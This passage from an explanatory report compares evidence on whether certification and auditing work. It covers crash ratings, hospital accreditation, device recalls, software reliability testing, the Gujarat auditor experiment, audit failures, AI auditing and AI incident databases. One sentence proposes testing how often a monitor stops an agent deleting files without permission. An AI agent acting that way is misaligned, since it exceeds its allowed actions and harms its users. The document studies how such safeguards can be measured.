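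Teoh and Lund also worked for the organisation that issues the ratings. For this study, they calculated a driver-only rating that left out the rear dummy. With the published overall ratings, drivers of cars rated marginal had a slightly lower death rate per crash than drivers of cars rated acceptable (126 per 100,000 against 135). But the difference between good and poor was still 67%, and the European researchers found a benefit using other tests and another method.

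### When every car passes

Only 17% of the vehicles IIHS tested in 2003 earned a good rating in the side test, but every vehicle it tested in 2010 did. The ratings probably encouraged carmakers to improve their designs, but carmakers had also promised to install head-protecting airbags, and federal rules on side impacts were coming. Teoh and Lund's comparison shows that the ratings predict deaths, but it doesn't measure how many lives the rating programme saved.

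A rating also stops helping buyers choose between new cars once every new car earns it. IIHS had this problem with its older frontal test, so in 2012 it added a harder one, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after similar adjustments.

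The 12% probably understates how well the test predicts deaths in the crashes it simulates. Federal databases don't identify those crashes, so the researchers could only count all frontal ones. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), an earlier study had found that, among vehicles that did well in the older test, about a quarter of serious and fatal frontal crashes were of this type. If the same share applied to deaths in poor-rated vehicles and the whole benefit came from these crashes, deaths in them would fall by about 48%. Nearly every vehicle now earns a good rating in this test too.

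### Hospital accreditation

The evidence on hospital accreditation is weaker than the evidence on car ratings, even though there are far more deaths to study in hospitals than in car models. To accredit a hospital, outside reviewers check whether it meets standards for how it is run and how it treats patients. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 studies from two decades that compared accredited hospitals with others, with their own past or with hospitals at a different level of accreditation. The largest study covered 4,400 hospitals, but 21 covered just one hospital each, and only one of the 76 was a randomised trial.

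Six studies linked hospital accreditation, or better compliance with its standards, to lower mortality, and another six found no such link. The six favourable studies all came from two schemes, one American and one Danish. Four studies found no relationship between accreditation and the share of patients readmitted within 30 days. Accredited hospitals tended to follow recommended procedures more closely and discharge patients sooner, but several studies found more stress among their staff.

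None of the studies of clinical outcomes found an overall negative effect. This counts slightly in accreditation's favour, but it might also mean that hospitals and researchers are less likely to publish bad results. One of the reviewers worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation body, though the team stated that the evidence on causation is inconclusive.

The South Korean study *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that heart-attack patients were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days if they went to an accredited hospital, even though accredited hospitals received sicker patients. But these patients were readmitted no less often and went home no sooner. The accredited hospitals may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to accreditation.

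*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compares death rates at newly accredited hospitals before and after accreditation. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack or stroke fell after accreditation, but they might have fallen anyway if treatment was improving everywhere. Hospitals that met the standards for patient care had lower mortality than those that didn't. This makes a real effect more believable, but well-run hospitals would probably meet those standards and save more patients even if accreditation had no effect.

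### Why stricter approval goes with more recalls

Comparing medical devices by their recalls can make the stricter assessment look harmful. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or gave original premarket approval between 2008 and 2017, and counted recalls up to the end of 2019. Premarket approval is the stricter assessment and, unlike 510(k), requires a clinical trial.

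| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Had a recall of the most serious class | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After accounting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.74 times the rate of recall (95% interval 2.19 to 3.44). For the most serious class of recall, the ratio was 7.30 (4.39 to 12.13).

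The trials almost certainly didn't make the devices worse. The FDA decides a device's route largely by how much harm it could do. Moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs usually go through 510(k), and high-risk devices such as implanted pacemakers need premarket approval. A pacemaker can hurt someone in more ways than a wheelchair can, and the FDA more often requires studies of high-risk devices after approval, which can uncover faults. Premarket approval might therefore prevent many failures even if the devices that go through it are recalled more often than 510(k) devices.

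Recall rates differ by kind of device, even among products that took the same route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* reports that, among devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023, the recall rate was 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for all others. This difference is also a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' finding that manufacturers recall medical AI more often when it lacks clinical validation.

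Several earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion from Dubin's, with one putting the risk of recall 11.5 times higher for 510(k) devices. Many of the earlier researchers looked only at recalled devices. In Dubin's data, 97.3% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so had 98.9% of all the devices. Other researchers probably counted each approved modification of a device as a new device. One such study had nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval and found that 0.45% had a serious recall, or about 27. Dubin and colleagues found 16 among 310. The numbers of recalled devices are similar, but the earlier study counted almost twenty times as many devices in total.

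A fairer test of premarket approval would compare equally risky devices that took different routes to market. Such devices exist because the FDA has cleared some high-risk devices through the easier 510(k) route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites a government count of 228 such clearances between 2003 and 2007. Researchers would still need to ask why the FDA let those devices take that route.

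They would also need a better outcome measure than recalls. Dubin and colleagues point out that a metal hip implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, although the stapler's recall was in the more serious class. The manufacturer of Essure, a sterilisation device with major safety concerns, withdrew it without a formal recall.

### Failures too rare to count

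A realistic target for a flight-control computer is a catastrophic failure rate below one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

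Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. They took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a whole ten-hour flight:

1. A chance of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours is a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.
2. The average time until a failure is therefore about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years.
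3. Running ten copies at once divides the wait by ten, to about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

At the end of this wait, the testers would expect to have seen one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate with any precision. A test with no failures doesn't help much. By the rule of three, even the looser target of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours to confirm with 95% confidence.

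Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a shorter test can give. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and the software runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance is 99% for the next ten hours, 50% for the next 1,000, and about one in a million for the next billion. A tester who has good reasons to expect reliable software can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

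Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, finding 130 failures took nearly 12 times as much running time as finding the first 40, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

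A developer might argue instead that its methods have always produced reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier project as an independent trial and again assume no prior knowledge. After *n* successes in *n* projects, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. This seriously limits any certificate that relies on a good process. In practice the evidence is usually even weaker, because new projects differ from old ones and few developers have ten products with proven failure rates.

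Testing is feasible for some critical software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. Wide use can also provide operating hours that testing can't. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people get this evidence only after they have come to depend on the product.

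### What the National Research Council found

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that evidence for the efficacy of software certification schemes was "hard to come by". It particularly criticized the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories evaluate the security of products such as operating systems. According to the committee, evaluated products had as many security flaws as other products, and sometimes more.

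Its main example was Microsoft Windows. The evaluation of Windows 2000 cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Windows Server 2003, which had not yet been evaluated under the scheme, had about half the rate of critical flaws. Microsoft credited better ways of catching coding errors, and the evaluation did not examine such errors in enough detail to affect them. One of the committee's members had taken part in this work at Microsoft. Comparing two versions can't show what would have happened to Windows 2000 without an evaluation, and the number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them. Still, a buyer who took the certificate as a sign of fewer flaws would have chosen the version with the higher rate of known critical flaws.

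Aircraft software had a much better safety record, and many people credited its certification standard, DO-178B. The standard requires more testing for software whose failure would be more dangerous. The National Research Council cites a study of certified software that found no discernible difference in remaining faults between Level A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and Level B, one step below. Software at both levels still contained serious defects. The main extra requirement at Level A was an expensive form of test coverage, so the study is evidence against that requirement. It can't show whether DO-178B as a whole works, because all the software it examined was certified.

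The committee thought the industry's safety culture was largely responsible for the good record, and that the standard might help mainly by encouraging that culture. If so, companies elsewhere could copy the paperwork and get little of the benefit. The committee wanted developers to state exactly what their software would do and provide evidence for it, much as in a safety case. It also found that progress was hard to assess because there was no coherent source of information about software failures.

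### Why crash ratings could be checked

A crash test measures something very close to the harm. If the side of a car caves in and crushes a dummy, it would probably crush a driver too. In the side test, the part of the rating most closely tied to deaths was the strength of the car's structure. A hospital's compliance with standards affects a patient only through many decisions by doctors and nurses, and the patient's illness may affect the outcome more than all those decisions.

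Results from a few tests also generalise better for physical objects than for software. A car that protects its driver in a crash at 31 mph will probably do almost as well at 32 mph. The National Research Council explains that a program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks nearly the same.

Crash tests also produce grades, so researchers can check whether risk falls with each better grade. Mueller describes a 2019 analysis by Teoh and Arbelaez that looked at measurements from the side test as well as grades. It found that better measurements were associated with lower death risk, so a car's exact result matters as well as whether it reaches a threshold. Some of the more favourable hospital studies likewise compared high compliance with low compliance. A pass/fail certificate lets researchers compare only certified and uncertified groups, and the members of each may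 vary widely.

Driver deaths in side crashes are rare. Teoh and Lund had 357 in about 53 million vehicle-years, and they could study them only because so many people drive and the government records every fatal crash on a public road. They identified each vehicle's exact model from part of its identification number and calculated exposure from registration data and a national sample of police reports. Because a model's structure stays the same for years, they could also combine several years of deaths under one rating. An AI system may change several times in a year, and each change makes earlier failures less informative about the current version.

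Crash ratings are narrower than most certificates. They predict whether people will survive a crash, not whether one will happen, so researchers can leave out much of the influence of drivers, roads and weather. Some AI safeguards could be assessed in a similarly narrow way. For example, a developer could test how often a monitor stops an agent that has started deleting files without permission, then compare the result with what happened when agents started doing this in real use.

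## What makes an auditor's verdict reliable?

A sound standard can still produce worthless certificates if auditors don't check properly or have a reason to hide what they find. Car insurers fund the IIHS crash ratings, so a carmaker that gets a poor result can't take its business to a more lenient tester. But most organisations that want a certificate choose and pay their own auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a competitor, and one who skips the expensive measurements can charge less. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half the plants, selected at random.

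### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification. But the plant hires and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. The full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

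Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
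2. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

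Near the end of the second year, the re-checkers also visited some of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the re-checkers found that only 41% did. So at most 41 of every 93 passes, or 44%, could have been correct. Since 41% of all the plants complied, the regulator learned almost nothing from a pass.

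The table compares the two sets of rules. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit, a range in which a false reading would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' compliance rate minus re-checkers', all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
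| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though the last two rows suggest that some auditors were still inventing readings. Plants may have caused part of the original gap by running their cleaning equipment on the day of the audit, since they knew that date in advance but not the date of the re-check. But plants under the new rules also knew the audit date, so this can't explain why the gap shrank.

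Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new rules, those firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so the new rules did not simply attract more honest firms.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Without random assignment, they would still have a reason to be lenient even if their work were re-checked, since plants could choose whom to hire. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy. When this began in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the existing trends, though something else could have changed at the same time.

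### Whether pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the reduction in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Few AI studies measure how a change in auditing affects the harm that audits are supposed to prevent.

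The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator did use those penalties, and about one plant in ten had lost its electricity or water supply at least once in the year before the study. A plant only slightly over the limit had less to fear from an accurate report.

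A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11, which is still about twice its standard error. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to keep the original readings, because those plants had long records of violations and also did badly on other pollutants.

Auditors reported that about 83% of readings met the limit under the old rules and about 68% under the new ones, even though the plants under the new rules were becoming cleaner. Judged by its pass rate alone, the new system would have looked like a failure. Similarly, a certifier that starts failing more clients may be getting better at its job.

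### Inspectors the employer didn't choose

A study of California workplaces also found that harm fell after outside inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that government inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones they hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and their cost fell by 26%, according to the Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title. The average injury therefore cost about 18% less, so the inspections may have been especially good at preventing serious injuries.

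The inspections had no detectable effect on firms' employment, sales or survival. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

The Department of Labor rated the evidence as "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the inspectors drew their random sample, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to inspect. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

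The study shows that random government inspections can reduce injuries, but not that they work better than audits the employer pays for. The American study of OHSAS 18001 estimated a larger reduction of 20% after certification. The two studies covered different workplaces and periods, so this doesn't show that certification works better either. Random inspections have the advantage of reaching employers who would never apply for a certificate.

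### The auditor's training, history and client

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than its buyer, paid for the audit.

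Nobody repeated these audits, so some of the factories with fewer reported violations may really have been better. A factory on its third visit from the same auditor has had time to fix its faults, and a supplier that pays for its own audit may be more confident of passing. Differences between factories are a weaker explanation for why trained auditors report more violations, because their training can't affect a factory before they arrive. Buyers might send their best teams to the worst factories, but it seems more likely that trained auditors notice more.

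Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

### A melon farm that scored 96

In July 2011, an auditor gave the packing facility at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a "superior" rating of 96 out of 100. The melons then caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that sickened 146 people in 28 states and killed 30 of them, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third-party food safety audits under scrutiny*. The same audit firm had rated the facility superior a year earlier.

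FDA inspectors later found dirty water pooling around the equipment, machinery that was hard to clean and no disinfectant in the water used to wash the melons. They also found listeria in 13 samples from the equipment and the fruit. Just Food's *Jensen Farms ignored FDA guidelines* reports that the auditor had noted several major and minor deficiencies and still awarded 96%. When a score is a sum of points, good marks on many small items can outweigh one potentially deadly fault.

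Jensen Farms had hired an audit company, Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work. But the congressional committee that investigated put much of the blame on what the auditors had checked. Associated Press' *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that the auditors had largely ignored the FDA's food safety guidance, and that a representative of one of the companies told the committee audits weren't meant to help clients improve their standards.

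The guidance was only a draft, and the FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* summarises the committee's findings, which noted that the FDA didn't regulate domestic food auditors either. An auditor could therefore ignore the best available advice without breaking a rule. After the outbreak, Primus Labs and the FDA said that retailers would require auditors to take samples from the facilities they visit. That change addresses the failure more directly than changing who pays auditors would have, because even an honest auditor will miss bacteria without testing for them.

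### The factory fire in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory against SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, which owns the standard, confirms this in its *Q & A* (2012). SA8000 covers health and safety, but many of the victims were trapped behind locked exit doors, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*.

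RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show very different conditions. A worker who spent five years at the factory told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights group, that fire extinguishers were there only on the days auditors came. If both accounts are true, the auditors may have reported what they saw, but the certificate described conditions that existed only during the audit. An unannounced second visit could have exposed this.

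In 2020, a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. The owners received no sentence. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* objects that the court overlooked the auditing system, which it says gave the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, no reason to improve safety. The two explanations are compatible, because even if someone started the fire deliberately, locked doors could have made it far deadlier.

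Survivors and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA with an Italian government office that handles complaints about multinational companies. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

The disasters show two ways auditors can reach a wrong verdict without taking a bribe. Each is a single case, so neither shows how often certified farms or factories fail.

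### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup, of faking compliance for its clients. Delve sells software that is supposed to use AI to help companies obtain security credentials, including SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. The writer, who claims to be a former client, alleges that Delve fabricated evidence of tests and board meetings and sent clients to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article in the business magazine Inc., describes a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of SOC 2 reports with identical wording.

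Delve denies the allegations. It says that its templates are only starting points, that overlap is normal when many companies adopt the same controls, and that clients can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms. Its founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and one of the founders described the removal as a parting of ways.

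These remain allegations, and some people have suggested that the writer has links to a competitor. Identical descriptions of a control could come from legitimately using the same template, but identical test results at hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain. One client, Wispr Flow, began an internal audit and said it had found gaps between its policies and its practice, but many companies would find such gaps if they looked.

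The dispute has consequences even for clients who acted in good faith. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face legal risk. Someone could test the central allegation by having a new auditor repeat some of the tests on a random sample of Delve's clients and comparing the results with those for clients of other platforms.

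### How AI auditing compares

Most AI auditing resembles Gujarat's old system in at least one important way. The table compares both Gujarat systems with ISO/IEC 42001 certification and with government institutes' tests of new models.

| Question | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | ISO/IEC 42001 | Government model tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | The company | The developer agrees to the test |
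| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company | Taxpayers |
| What can the auditor examine? | The plant, on planned visits | The same | Records, staff and a sample of controls | What the developer provides |
| Does anyone repeat the work? | Very rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | Accreditors assess the certifier, but routine repeat audits aren't required | Not routinely |

Employers covered by Local Law 144 also pay the auditor and see the results before anyone else. AIUC accredits the auditors for a certificate that helps AIUC sell insurance.

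Access is a bigger problem in AI than it was in Gujarat, where auditors could put a probe in the chimney. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Developers that share more usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor who depends on the company for access may hesitate to offend it even if somebody else pays the fee.

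The paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and requiring people to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Philanthropists, investors, insurers and the AI companies themselves would fund public reviews of audit quality. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

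Disclosure is probably the weakest of these remedies. In Gujarat, everyone already knew that the plants paid the auditors, and before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. An auditor of auditors comes closer to what worked there, provided it repeats some of the audits as well as reviewing paperwork. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market, though the stricter rules would apply to them too.

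Auditors need a reason to report faults as well as the training to find them, so better qualifications may help less than people expect. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 assurance professionals and experts, who generally supported accrediting or certifying assessors but disagreed about who should do it. The study concludes that accreditation or certification would not solve every problem. Gujarat's auditors already had the required degrees and the regulator's approval, and many still reported false readings.

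### What independence costs

The flat fee under Gujarat's new system was 21,000 rupees, or almost 90%, higher than the average price under the old rules, and the re-checks added to the cost. The old price was lower partly because auditors didn't take all the measurements. The researchers had to raise the money for the central fund, but a permanent scheme would need a tax or a levy on the companies that need audits.

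Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and all were supposed to measure the same pollutants in the same way. Far fewer teams can examine the most capable AI models, and a random draw might assign an expert on cyberattacks to a medical chatbot. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia to cover the necessary skills. A regulator could also draw at random from a short list of qualified teams, which would keep some of the benefit of random assignment.

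Companies also have good reasons to care who the auditor is. The deepest audits require access to model internals and security arrangements, which a careless auditor might leak. As long as audits are voluntary, a developer that can't choose its auditor may share less or refuse the audit, and the public could then know less than it does now. Rotating auditors frequently also has a drawback, because a new auditor may take months to understand a company's systems. However, the study of supplier audits suggests that familiarity can also make auditors report fewer violations.

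Changing who pays can replace one conflict of interest with another. A government might want a favourable report on an AI company it regards as a national champion, and an insurer mainly cares about the losses it covers. Companies in the United States kept paying their own auditors even after the accounting scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Three former heads of the country's financial regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

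Re-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, because they can work even when the client chooses and pays the auditor. If an auditor falsifies ten reports a year and a second team repeats a random 20% of audits, the team has an 89% chance of re-examining at least one of the false reports. At 5%, the chance is still 40%. The penalty for a false report would have to be large enough to deter auditors. The second team would also need the same access as the first and the same version of the AI system, so the developer would have to keep a copy of whatever the auditor tested.

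Some findings are much easier to repeat than others. A second team can run the same 3,000 requests through a model and count the harmful answers, allowing for some random variation. But if an auditor concludes that a company has a good safety culture, another competent auditor might honestly disagree, and it would be unfair to cut the first one's pay. Re-checks also can't fix a bad test. At Jensen Farms, a second auditor using the same checklist might well have given the facility the same score of 96.

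## Can today's AI incident records supply failure rates?

For most kinds of AI, today's incident records can't supply failure rates. They list only the failures that somebody made public, which are part of the numerator, and they don't record how much people used the systems that failed, which is the denominator. Better auditing wouldn't fix this, because somebody would still have to compare the auditors' verdicts with later outcomes. Several research groups have tried to supply the missing data.

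### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that covers harms and near-harms from deployed AI. Editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, the highest incident number was 1828.

The OECD relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it could plausibly do so) and unrelated news. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older cases.

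By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Many of the hazards are only warnings. One entry from 2 December covers interviews in which Elon Musk said AI could lead to human extinction, and another covers the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. The same event can also appear twice, because the software adds articles to an event for only four days and will probably treat later ones as a new event.

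The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model classifies 1,600 incidents from the database by cause, type of risk and severity. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore only one piece of evidence.

The classifications are uncertain even when people make them. In a pilot test reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each other, but the reviewers' initial agreement on severity was so low that matching it doesn't show the models rate severity reliably.

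### Why more reports need not mean more risk

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024, as Booth (2026) reported in TIME from the AI Incident Database. But people also used AI much more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate the two for one kind of harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They estimated how often this happened in the United States:

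1. From published user numbers and web traffic, they estimated that weekly chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all chatbots.
3. From OpenAI's own tests, they estimated that about 60% of replies in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

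| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the chance that any one conversation was harmful fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had grown sixfold.

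The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% figure is probably too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may have improved less. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at only 59%. The database count is little more reliable, because three of the 12 incidents from 2025 were safety tests and another three each summarised many cases.

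Changes in what journalists write about also affect the counts. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage have grown while others' have shrunk. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is a reason to be less alarmed by rising totals, but it doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because more stories about AI companies' profits would also lower the share.

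Incident counts can rise because an editor looked for more cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with the 108 Atherton had reported for the three months to January. The later batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched for older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

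The databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database includes near-harms, whereas the OECD calls something an incident only if harm occurred. They also ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people, should count once or many times. In the AI Incident Database, Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, counts as one incident, as does a name-reading system that reportedly skipped some graduates at a college ceremony.

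### Driverless cars as a test case

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance, where health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. The paper applies them to 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025.

The first correction is for delay. The average delay before a report was 170 days, but the fitted curve has a median of only about 17 days, because a few very late reports raise the average. Under that curve, about 59% of the incidents that will ever reach the database do so within 30 days. If the database holds six incidents 30 days after the day they occurred, the best estimate of that day's eventual total is 6/0.59, or about ten. The correction doesn't account for incidents that the press never reports.

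Abraham and colleagues next divided the number of incidents by exposure, using the miles that companies report to the California DMV. The number of incidents stayed about the same from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. That may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

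They also considered adjusting for publicity. For driverless cars, they decided that bursts of news coverage were too short to matter. For deepfakes, they measured public attention by the number of Google searches for the word.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days, so the researchers could check the database against a much fuller record. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20. The researchers also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

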